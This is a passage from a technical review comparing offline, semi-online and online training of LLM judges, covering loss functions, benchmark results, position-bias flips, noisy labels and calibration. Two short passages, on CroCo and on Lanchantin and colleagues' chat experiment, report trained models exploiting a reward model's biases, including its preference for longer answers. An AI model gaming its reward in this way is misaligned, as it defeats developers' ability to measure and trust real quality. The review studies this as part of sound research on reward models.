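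The losses differ in how hard they push the right verdict above the wrong one. Let *m* be the right token's log-probability minus the wrong one's. With only two possible verdicts, and σ as in the DPO loss, the four losses are:

- SFT: −ln σ(*m*)
- a DPO-style loss without a reference model: −ln σ(0.1*m*)
- temperature loss: −ln σ(*m*/5)
- margin loss: 10 − *m*, or zero once *m* exceeds 10

The table gives the rate at which each loss falls as *m* rises, and the benchmark scores. JudgerBenchV2 is the researchers' own benchmark, labelled by a majority vote of three large models. RMB is an older benchmark whose tasks include choosing the best of several answers.

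| Loss on the verdict | Push at *m* = 0 | Push at *m* = 5 | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.50 | 0.007 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 89.5 | 69.9 |
| DPO-style | 0.05 | 0.038 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 90.1 | 69.5 |
| Temperature | 0.10 | 0.054 | 59.4 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 90.3 | 70.0 |
| Margin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |

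The DPO-style and temperature losses barely changed the four-benchmark average. The margin loss raised it by 2.2 points, perhaps because its gradient stayed at full strength until the right verdict was about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. About two thirds of that gain came from RMB, and the average gain on the other three benchmarks was 1.0 point.

The weak result for the DPO-style loss says little about DPO on whole traces, which also compares good and bad reasoning.

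### When plain SFT works

The SFT result in CompassJudger-2 seems to conflict with earlier evidence. In the studies by Mahan, Ye, Huang and their colleagues, SFT on correct traces changed accuracy by less than two points. In CompassJudger-2, SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 79.7 to 89.5 on RewardBench and from 23.2 to 61.8 on JudgeBench. The RewardBench score is also higher than the 85.3 that the same model reached with GRPO in Think-J, although the two papers used different test setups and started from slightly different baseline scores.

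The source of the traces probably explains much of the difference. The earlier studies mostly used traces from models the same size as the ones they trained, while Zhang and colleagues used a teacher ten times as large as the model they trained and a broader collection of judgments. Some of the JudgeBench gain may come from training on similar questions, because the training set included judgments of answers to MMLU questions and JudgeBench draws on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

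Training on general reasoning traces can also help. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models on 800,000 traces from R1 but did not train them specifically as judges. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, the 8B version scored 58.4 on the checkable half of PPE, within a point of J1 and 5.4 points above EvalPlanner. On RewardBench it scored 73.7, well below J1's 85.7.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) argues for a form of SFT without a teacher. The judge writes several traces for each example, trains on those with the correct verdict, and then writes the next set. The paper cites evidence that this method is competitive with online reinforcement learning, and adopts it because training stays simple and stable with millions of examples. It also argues that a teacher's traces differ from the judge's own and that the choice of teacher strongly affects the result.

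Tool-using judges also provide evidence on whether a teacher is needed. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained two variants of a judge that can run code during an evaluation. One learned from a teacher's traces before reinforcement learning and the other, called Zero, did not. With 4B models, Zero led on most of the reported measures as both a pairwise and a pointwise judge. With 8B pointwise judges, each variant led on about half of the measures.

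At 32B, judges from different projects reached similar scores by different routes. Zhang and colleagues report these results for judges built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Judge | Training | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2 | Offline, SFT with margin loss | 92.6 | 73.0 |
| RISE-Judge | Offline, DPO | 92.7 | 73.7 |
| RM-R1 | Online reinforcement learning | 92.9 | 73.0 |

The table shows that offline training can produce a competitive 32B judge, at least on these two benchmarks. The judges used different data, so the results don't establish that offline and online training are equally good.

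### J1 on Qwen3-32B

Most of these results come from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Whitehouse and colleagues later applied online training to Qwen3-32B, which already reasons at length before it answers. They trained it on pairwise and pointwise judging together, and its average over five benchmarks rose 3.5 points, from 77.3 to 80.8. Llama-3.3-70B gained 10.7 points, from 64.3 to 75.0.

A model with fewer errors has less room to improve, so the next table also gives the share of errors that training removed.

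| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Errors removed | Qwen3-32B | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable | 65.7 → 72.9 | 21% | 66.5 → 76.8 | 31% |
| RewardBench | 85.4 → 93.3 | 54% | 90.9 → 93.6 | 30% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 → 82.7 | 43% | 88.1 → 90.3 | 18% |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 → 60.0 | 22% | 70.8 → 71.4 | 2% |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 → 69.3 | 36% | 70.0 → 77.1 | 24% |

Online training removed a smaller share of Qwen3's errors on four of the five benchmarks. The 0.6-point gain on JudgeBench is far too small to distinguish from zero. The exception was the checkable half of PPE, where online training removed a larger share, helped by a 15-point gain on graduate-level science questions. Training on two kinds of judging explains part of that gain, because a Qwen3 judge trained only on pairwise comparison scored 74.6. That judge still improved by 8.1 points, slightly more than the Llama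 judge did.

Whitehouse and colleagues did not train an offline judge from Qwen3-32B, and we cannot tell from the Llama results whether DPO would have produced a similar gain or a smaller one. In their experiments, the choice of base model mattered more than whether training was offline or online. Untrained Qwen3-32B averaged 77.3, higher than both trained 70B Llama judges, EvalPlanner (73.2) and J1 (75.0).

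### Cost, engineering, stability and data reuse

Online training needs more hardware. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) trained biomedical judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on a teacher's traces and with the J1 recipe. SFT ran on a single A100 GPU, while one pass of online training used eight H100s, even though both updated only small added weight matrices. Whitehouse and colleagues used eight A100s for their 8B judge and 64 for their 70B judge.

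Much of the extra compute in online training goes to generating text during training, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes as usually slow. Offline training saves less compute than it seems to if developers first have to generate the traces, but they can do that separately on whatever GPUs are free.

Offline training is simpler to engineer only if the traces are easy to obtain. An online system has to combine text generation, reward checks and model updates in one program, but libraries such as verl provide most of this. The offline version of Think-J needed a critic and a pipeline to build the trace pairs. Huang and colleagues found that repeating the process made it cumbersome, and recommend GRPO with carefully designed rewards.

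Those rewards can also make online training go wrong. Poor reward weights left the 32B Think-J judge well below its untrained score. None of the offline variants in the paper caused a comparable drop, although Huang and colleagues tested fewer of them. Among the online methods, response length grew steadily with GRPO but fluctuated after a certain point with PPO and Reinforce++.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares the noise in the two objectives. GRPO and PPO estimate the reward from individual samples, so the estimate is noisy, whereas the DPO loss for a given pair of traces can be calculated exactly. However, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher reward, so a smooth training curve is not evidence of a better judge.

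The source of the reward also affects stability. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO for a 9B chat model on Danish tasks, with an external reward model scoring the answers. Offline training raised the average score by about 0.6 and held the gain, while online training stayed within 0.2 of the starting score and varied more. The paper attributes the online result to a feedback loop in which the chat model learns to exploit the reward model's biases. A judge rewarded for matching fixed labels is less exposed to this problem, but it could arise when a learned model scores the judge's reasoning.

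Offline data are easier to reuse. DPO does not depend on how the traces were generated, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* points out, so developers can combine traces from earlier judges, stronger models and human critics. They can also inspect and correct the data before training. However, traces from another model may be very unlike the judge's own, which limits reuse.

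### Conditions that favour each route

Offline training is the better first choice if a developer has only one or two GPUs, has a large set of checked traces, or can get them from a much stronger model. It also suits projects in which people must review the training material, such as those with medical or legal content, and projects whose only available reward comes from a model with known biases. For a 70B judge, the expected loss in accuracy from training offline is small on most of the benchmarks tested.

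The case for online training is strongest for judges of about 8B parameters that have no suitable teacher. J1's results support it most clearly for mathematics and other questions with checkable answers. It requires labels reliable enough to serve as rewards, enough mixed groups to learn from, and time to test the reward settings. Developers starting from a strong reasoning model such as Qwen3-32B should first measure how often it fails on their task before any training, since the gain may be too small to justify training it.

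Offline and online training can also be combined. *OSReward* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The developers first used SFT on 96,600 filtered examples, which left the judge too willing to accept failed attempts as successes. They then applied reinforcement learning to about 3,100 examples, mostly failed attempts that the judge had accepted. On these examples, the judge was wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but right in some randomly sampled judgements. Such examples are likely to produce the mixed groups that GRPO needs. Selecting them also limited the compute-intensive online stage to about 3% as many examples as the offline stage.

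## Refreshing the training samples in rounds

Offline and online training are two ends of a range, defined by how many times the program updates the judge before it samples new traces. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, uses *s* for this number. Fully online training has an *s* of 1, and offline training has an infinite *s* because the program never samples again.

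Many published judges fall between the two. Think-J's GRPO run made four updates from each batch of rollouts, so its *s* was 4. EvalPlanner made up to 1,000 updates in each of its two DPO rounds. A DPO round in Think-J took somewhere between 19 and 307 updates, depending on the number of GPUs.

### The steps of iterated DPO

Iterated DPO repeats offline training with new traces from the latest judge. Each round has four steps:

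1. The current judge writes several traces for each preference pair.
2. A program checks the verdicts and builds trace pairs, as in ordinary offline training.
3. DPO trains the judge on those trace pairs.
4. The developer tests saved versions on held-out preference pairs, and the best one writes the traces for the next round.

The developer also has to decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest judge. Replacing it loosens the restraint on drift. As shown earlier, the best judge after one round is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β). If that judge becomes the reference for the next round, the exponent doubles, and after *K* rounds:

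$$\pi_K(y|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Running *K* rounds of DPO with a new reference each time is the same as running one round with a beta of β/*K*. In the earlier example, with two equally likely traces, rewards of 1 and 0, and a beta of 1, the better trace had a probability of 0.73 after one round. This rises to 0.88 after two rounds and 0.95 after three if each round uses a new reference, but stays at 0.73 if every round uses the original one. DPO has no finite optimum on verdict-sorted trace pairs, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

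The evidence on which choice works better is mixed. Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the reference at every refresh when they trained a model on mathematics. Without this, its answers were more likely to become extremely short and less accurate. They kept the original reference for chat. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a chat model's win rate under ordinary iterated DPO fell from 28.7 in the second round to 23.4 in the third. Using the average of earlier models as the reference raised the third-round win rate to 31.6, and an average with learned weights raised it to 38.8. The papers on Think-J and EvalPlanner do not specify the reference for later rounds, so anyone reproducing them should test both options.

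### Three rounds in Think-J

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on each of two datasets. The RewardBench scores below combine ordinary and harder chat in one column:

| Dataset and round | Chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, round 1 | 81.8 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 83.2 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, round 2 | 82.5 | 87.2 | 74.8 | 82.5 |
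| HelpSteer2-Preference, round 3 | 82.8 | 87.4 | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| HH-RLHF, round 1 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| HH-RLHF, round 2 | 81.1 | 84.6 | 70.5 | 78.4 |
| HH-RLHF, round 3 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 72.6 | 78.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds can improve results further. The HelpSteer2-Preference results do not support this, since they were the same after the third round as after the first. On HH-RLHF, the two extra rounds added 1.6 points, about one and a half standard errors.

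The reasoning score on HH-RLHF is better evidence of a gain. It rose by 5.6 points, more than three standard errors, while the chat score fell by 2.9. The later rounds therefore seem to have changed the judge's strengths more than its overall accuracy. The reasoning gain could come from the fresh traces, the extra training in those rounds or both, because Huang and colleagues did not test the same number of updates on the first round's traces.

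### The second round in EvalPlanner

For EvalPlanner, Saha and colleagues used 5,000 preference pairs in the first round of training and about 17,000 new pairs in the second. The updated judge wrote new plans for the second set, then carried them out. Its RewardBench score rose from 92.3 to 93.9.

A single round on all 22,000 pairs scored 92.5, so the additional pairs alone do not explain the gain. The two-round judge scored 1.4 points higher, a difference of about two standard errors. However, each round could last up to 1,000 updates, so two rounds may have meant more training. This comparison is still better evidence for refreshing than Think-J provides, because both versions used the same set of preference pairs.

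EvalPlanner may have gained more than Think-J did on HelpSteer2-Preference because it used new preference pairs. If a judge has already learned the right verdict for a pair, new traces for that pair contain few errors to learn from. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) suggests a similar explanation for why a chat model trained on the same prompts in every round got worse in its third.

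*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a judge that evaluates answers about images. Its scores improved by 10% on average in the first of four rounds and by about 3% in each later round. The share of generated data that passed the training filter rose from 19% to 43%. A better judge can therefore produce more usable data, but this does not apply to methods that need both a correct and an incorrect trace for each pair.

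### Longer answers in later rounds

Chat models trained with iterated DPO often write longer answers with each round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round when the loss had no length penalty. With the penalty, new rounds kept improving the model, but extra passes over the first round's data did not.

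*AIPO* (2024) suggests that the problem comes from pairs of answers that are too similar, because the same model wrote both. Many reward models also give longer answers higher scores. A verdict reward does not, so a judge is less likely to develop this problem.

### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct test of how often to refresh. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer mathematics problems and chat prompts, so their model was not a judge. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with a known solution, and DPO learned from one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. GRPO used the same rule as its reward. The accuracies were:

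| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the training samples every 100 updates was enough to remove the disadvantage of offline training. On NuminaMath, which has 1,980 test problems, semi-online DPO scored about 3 points higher than offline DPO, a gap of roughly two standard errors. The semi-online and online methods all scored within a point of each other.

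For chat, there was no known right answer, so a scalar reward model scored the answers. DPO learned from the best and worst answer to each prompt. The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of chat prompts, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges:

| Method | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
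| Untrained | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The original table appears to swap the headings of the middle two score columns. The headings here match the scores in another table in the paper.)

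Offline DPO was again clearly worse than the refreshed versions. GRPO did best on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, while a version of DPO did best on the other three measures.

Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for chat, although it had worked well for mathematics. Dataset size may explain the difference. The chat experiment had 1,000 prompts and a batch size of 32, so 100 updates covered every prompt about three times. The mathematics experiment had about 260,000 problems and a batch size of 64, so 100 updates covered 2.5% of them. The number of passes over the data between refreshes may therefore matter more than the number of updates. The learning rate was the same in both experiments, but other settings differed.

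The choice of loss mattered much less than refreshing the training samples. In mathematics, pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one made no substantial difference to DPO, and neither did combining its loss with GRPO's. Adding an SFT term did not help either, because the preferred answers did not become much less likely during training.

### Which results should apply to judges

The mathematics results are more relevant to judges than the chat results because a fixed rule provides the reward in both mathematics and judge training. In the chat experiment, the model could exploit the reward model's preference for long answers, and its answers did get longer. The large gains in that experiment are therefore a poor guide to how much refreshing the samples would help a judge.

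Even the mathematics results may overstate the benefit for judges. Lucky guesses are more common in judging than in mathematics, and sampling new traces does not fix this. The offline judges in Think-J also trailed GRPO by only one or two points on RewardBench, so refreshing has only a small gap to close there.

Judges could also drift towards very short answers. At the start of the mathematics training, shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so the model could raise its reward by writing less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the same incentive when used as a judge, because before training it judged more accurately without reasoning. A warm start may reduce the incentive, but developers should track the length of reasoning traces and try replacing the reference model if they start to shrink.

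The order of the training data may also matter. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on chat alone, and the chat training lowered its MATH500 score from 58.7 to 33.3. A model trained on both from the start scored 57.3. A judge might lose accuracy similarly if each round covered a different kind of preference pair, so mixing the kinds in every round is safer.

For a judge with 10,000 preference pairs and a batch size of 64, one pass takes about 156 updates. Refreshing the samples every 50 to 100 updates would be a reasonable first trial. Between refreshes, the program can generate all the traces in parallel, which avoids much of the waiting in fully online training. If training suddenly becomes unstable, Lanchantin and colleagues recommend raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits updates when gradients are close to zero. They set it to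 0.0001 for mathematics.

### The coverage argument

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason why fresh samples might help. A fixed dataset contains little information about texts that the reference model rarely writes, but the trained model may write them often. Offline methods can guarantee a good result only if the data cover every text that the trained model might favour. If the reference model wrote the data, this means that some constant *C* must satisfy the following for every prompt, every text and every model that training could produce:

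$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} \le C$$

Suppose a judge can write three traces. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third, so the third is missing from the data. With the same rewards and beta as before, the ideal judge gives the first two traces probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. But a judge with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 has almost the same ratio between the first two, and therefore almost the same DPO loss. If the third trace rambles without reaching a verdict, this judge fails on a tenth of its attempts, and the data contains no examples that would train it to stop.

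In online training, the third trace would appear in about one rollout in ten and receive a reward of 0. In iterated DPO, it would appear when the judge wrote traces for the next round and could then become a rejected trace.

Song and colleagues prove that online methods need a weaker form of coverage than offline methods, because a bounded reward and a KL penalty keep the trained model near the reference. If rewards lie between −*R* and *R*, the KL divergence is at most 2*R*/β. For a judge with a maximum reward of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.001, this limit is 2,000 nats, which is too high to have any practical effect, so protection would have to come mainly from checking the judge's verdicts on fresh traces.

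That protection may be more reliable for judges than in the setting Song and colleagues study. Their online methods use a reward model learned from the original data, which can score unfamiliar answers wrongly. For judges, a rule can compare any readable verdict with the label, however unfamiliar the reasoning. But fresh traces do not add new questions, so a judge trained only on chat could still do badly on code.

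Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO. With a 2.8B model that summarised Reddit posts, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The fresh samples had no labels, so the gain came from the KL penalty. The hybrid still did worse than PPO, which suggests that limiting divergence accounts for only part of online training's advantage.

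In theory, offline data can also sometimes be enough even if it doesn't contain the best answer. If a model learns from two answers that a feature is desirable, it may correctly favour a third answer with more of it. Similarly, a judge might learn from a few traces that checking the arithmetic is useful and apply this to problems outside the dataset.

### The argument from easier checking

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage is not the whole explanation. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts with offline and online DPO, using the same settings and number of updates. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original preference data picked the best and worst. Online DPO won more often, even though both versions used the same regularisation towards a reference model.

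This result is puzzling because the new summaries contain no new information about human preferences. The reward model was trained only on the data used for offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same model under idealised conditions. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, the win rate barely improved.

They suggest that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model needs less data to learn how to recognise one. Online training then only has to search models that would do well under a simple reward model, while offline training searches a much larger set. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the summariser was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the summariser.

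This explanation does not work well for judges that learn from a verdict reward. Neither DPO nor GRPO learns a separate reward model in that case, because a program compares each verdict with the label. The comparison is easy only because the label gives the answer. Without a label, checking a verdict is as hard as reaching one, because when there are two possible verdicts, finding that "A" is wrong also establishes that "B" is right.

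Checking the reasoning may still be easier than writing it. In the sorting problem from the introduction, confirming that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 is easier than noticing that this comparison determines the verdict. The argument could therefore apply to MetaRM, the reward model that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained to score a judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. But their tests of GPT-5 mini show that checking reasoning can be hard without a human explanation to compare it with.

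## Testing the finished judge

A judge can score well on a benchmark and still reverse its verdict when the answers swap places, reach the right verdict for a bad reason, or give high rewards to useless answers. The checks below are ordered roughly by how much work they take, from a second pass over the test pairs with the answers swapped to training another model.

### Swapping the answers

To measure position bias, developers run the judge on each pair in both orders and count how often its verdict flips. Whitehouse and colleagues did this on the half of PPE whose answers can be checked. In the table, the share of pairs judged correctly in only one order is the sum of the accuracies in the two orders minus twice the position-consistent accuracy.

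| Judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one | Right in neither | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 54.4 | 30.2 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 44.1 |
| EvalPlanner 8B, offline | 52.7 | 37.3 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 25.7 |
| J1 8B, online | 58.8 | 39.1 | 39.4 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| J1 70B, online | 72.6 | 61.2 | 22.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 |

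At 8B parameters, the online judge was more accurate than the offline one but less stable, with a flip rate 11 points higher. This gap is not sampling noise, because with about 12,700 pairs the standard error of each flip rate is around 0.4 points.

However, EvalPlanner was often wrong in both orders. Of the pairs it got either right in both orders or wrong in both, it was right on 54%, compared with 65% for J1 and 59% for the untrained model. Offline training made the 8B judge's verdicts more consistent across orders, but the consistent verdicts were right less often than before.

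The consistency reward, which J1 receives only when it judges a pair correctly in both answer orders, cut the flip rate by 8 points without raising average accuracy. The share of pairs that J1 got right in only one order fell by 10.6 points, of which 4.8 points moved to "right in both" and 5.8 to "right in neither".

In most rows, the share of pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped is slightly lower than the share judged correctly in only one order, probably because an unreadable verdict counts as an error but not as a flip. The gap is 5.1 points for EvalPlanner, 2.6 for J1 and 0.1 for J1 with the consistency reward. Developers should count unreadable verdicts separately, because they can make a judge look more stable than it is.

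On JudgeBench, J1 flipped slightly less often than EvalPlanner (27.7% against 30.5%), but with 350 pairs this difference is within the margin of error. The 70B version of J1 still flipped on about one in five pairs in both benchmarks. Other researchers cannot easily repeat these measurements because, according to *JudgePanel* (2026), a paper on training compact judges, J1's code and model weights were still unreleased in August 2026.

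Counting how many verdicts flip when the answers are swapped can reveal inconsistency that comparing accuracy between the two orders misses. J1's accuracy on PPE differed by only 0.8 points between orders, yet more than a third of its verdicts flipped. A judge that always picks the first answer would flip every verdict but still score 50% in both orders if the better answer comes first in half the pairs.

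The direction of the flips helps identify their cause. A flip means the judge chose the same position twice. If 180 out of 200 flips favour the first position, the judge has a strong position bias. If they split evenly, the judge probably has no clear preference on close pairs, and small changes to the prompt change its choice.

### Ties and flips are different faults

The 8B pointwise version of J1 scored the better answer higher in 53.8% of the PPE pairs, gave equal scores in 9.4%, and scored the worse answer higher in the remaining 36.8%. The best 8B pairwise judge had a position-consistent accuracy of 43.9%, but that measure is stricter because the judge has to pick the better answer in both orders. Random guessing would get 25% on it, compared with 50% for a pointwise judge that never ties.

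Giving half credit for ties makes the comparison fairer. The pointwise judge then scores 58.5%, almost exactly the average accuracy of the two pairwise versions of J1. It is therefore about as good at telling the answers apart, with the advantage that their order cannot affect its scores.

A developer can see a tie as soon as the judge has scored both answers, and can then sample more scores and average them, or pass the pair to a person. Detecting a flip requires running the judge again with the answers swapped, because the verdict from a single run looks normal. When the judge supplies rewards, tied answers receive the same reward, so the comparison contributes nothing. With a flip, the reward goes to whichever answer was in the favoured position.

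Developers can turn flips into ties by running the judge in both orders and accepting only verdicts that agree. J1 would then give no decision on more than a third of the PPE pairs but would be right on about 65% of the others. The pointwise judge decided far more pairs and was right on 59% of those. Which judge is better depends on how much worse a wrong decision is than no decision.

A larger pointwise judge can tie more often than a smaller one. The 70B version tied on 13.7% of PPE pairs and 16.6% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 9.4% and 8.0% for the 8B version.

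### Noisy labels and unfamiliar data

To test how bad training labels affect judges, Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into four groups by how trustworthy the labels were. They estimated this from the difference between an external reward model's scores for the two answers in each pair. They then trained Think-J and a scalar reward model on the groups.

The scalar reward model matched or beat Think-J on the two groups with better labels. On the two with worse labels, its accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below random guessing, while Think-J's stayed relatively stable. Huang and colleagues show these results only in a chart.

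A model that learns nothing should score about 50%, so a score below that suggests the scalar reward model learned some preferences backwards. This can happen when most labels for one type of pair are wrong. If 60% of those labels are reversed, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the better answer a 40% chance of winning.

Online training partly protects a judge from wrong labels. Suppose the judge picks the truly better answer 95% of the time, but the label marks the other answer as better. With eight rollouts per group, all eight contradict the label in 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and the verdict reward then provides no training signal. In the other 34%, the few rollouts that agree with the wrong label receive large advantages.

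Think-J's offline method lacks this protection, because its critic writes an argument for whichever verdict matches the label. The online version should therefore be less affected by bad labels. Huang and colleagues do not specify which version they used in the experiment, so their results cannot confirm this.

The external reward model may also be a poor guide to label quality. A small score difference can mean a wrong label, two answers of similar quality, or a mismatch between the model's scoring and people's preferences.

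Results on the complete datasets are less clear. The next table compares RewardBench scores after training on HelpSteer2-Preference and on HH-RLHF, which gave worse Think-J judges:

| Model and method | HelpSteer2-Preference | HH-RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, scalar reward model | 83.9 | 79.7 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Think-J | 84.1 | 81.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scalar reward model | 77.3 | 79.0 | +1.7 |
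| Qwen2.5-7B, Think-J | 85.3 | 82.0 | −3.3 |

Think-J scored higher in every comparison, but its scores did not consistently drop less when the data changed. It may be more robust only when the labels are very poor.

Wrong labels in the test set also distort the result. If a judge has true accuracy *p* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

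If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 85% of the time scores 78%, and a perfect judge scores 90%. People should therefore recheck a sample of the pairs where the judge and the label disagree before the developer counts every disagreement as the judge's error.

Developers can test a judge on unfamiliar data by holding out an entire source, such as one dataset or one model's answers. Randomly held-out pairs from the training sources are too similar to the training data to reveal some faults, such as the poor generalisation of Mahan and colleagues' SFT judge.

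### Whether the reasoning supports the verdict

Hong and colleagues point out that a verdict reward does not directly supervise the judge's choice of criteria. A correct verdict can therefore hide two different faults in the judge's reasoning.

The reasoning may not support the verdict, as in the earlier example about soldiers building a line, or it may support the verdict but be wrong or irrelevant, as in the French Revolution example.

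*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures whether a judge's critique is consistent with its verdict, separately from accuracy and stability. A simple way to test this consistency is to remove the verdict from each trace and ask another model which answer the reasoning favours. A different choice from the original verdict indicates that the critique doesn't support it.

Finding false or irrelevant reasoning takes more work, because someone has to check its main claims against the answers. In a sample of 200 correct verdicts, a measured fault rate of 30% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem.

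Developers can also edit the answers. In the sorting problem, they could correct the order of the numbers in the tidy sentence so that both answers are right. If the judge still reports an arithmetic error in that sentence, its reasoning does not depend on the answer's content.

Both training routes have produced judges with such faults: Ye and colleagues' DPO-trained judge and the online-trained RM-R1. Their tests used different measures, so we cannot tell from them which route produces better reasoning.

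### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its verdicts are right when it gives them a confidence of 80%. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

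Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second. The first group makes up 60% of the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

A judge can have a low ECE without being useful. If it is right on 70% of pairs and always reports 70% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which verdicts to trust. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right and 0 if wrong), can distinguish this judge from one whose confidence is more informative. This judge scores 0.21. A judge that reports 90% on half the pairs and 50% on the rest, and is right at those rates, has the same accuracy and ECE but a lower, and so better,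 Brier score of 0.17.

Generative judges do not automatically provide a usable confidence estimate. One option is to sample several traces and take the share that reach the same verdict. Online training probably makes this share too high, because the verdict reward gives no credit for expressing doubt. A judge that is 60% sure of answer A maximises its expected reward by choosing A every time. DPO on traces sorted by verdict can cause the same problem, because it has no finite target margin. Developers should measure calibration after training, whichever method they use.

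Agnihotri and Kapoor built their company's judge to produce calibrated probabilities. It has 26.1 billion parameters and writes no reasoning. Instead, a trained output layer assigns a probability to each option, such as "correct" and "incorrect". They correct these probabilities in two steps:

1. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the probabilities. An option that receives 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other gets 0.65.
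2. They adjust the average with a formula that has two constants, *a* and *b*, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers:

$$r = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

For example, if *a* were 0.6 and *b* were 0, a probability of 0.95 would become 0.85. The same formula could adjust a generative judge's vote shares.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used this judge to train Qwen3-1.7B. On 25,600 answers written during training, the judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077. A judge with the same underlying model and corrections, but which took its confidence from ordinary token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141 and a Brier score of 0.106.

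Calibration was worse on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. A judge that looks calibrated overall can be overconfident on hard cases, so developers should check calibration at each level of difficulty.

### Training another model with the judge

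Judges that agree equally well with labels can have very different effects when they supply rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using the large model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. That model labelled the training data for smaller judges and later scored the models trained with those judges.

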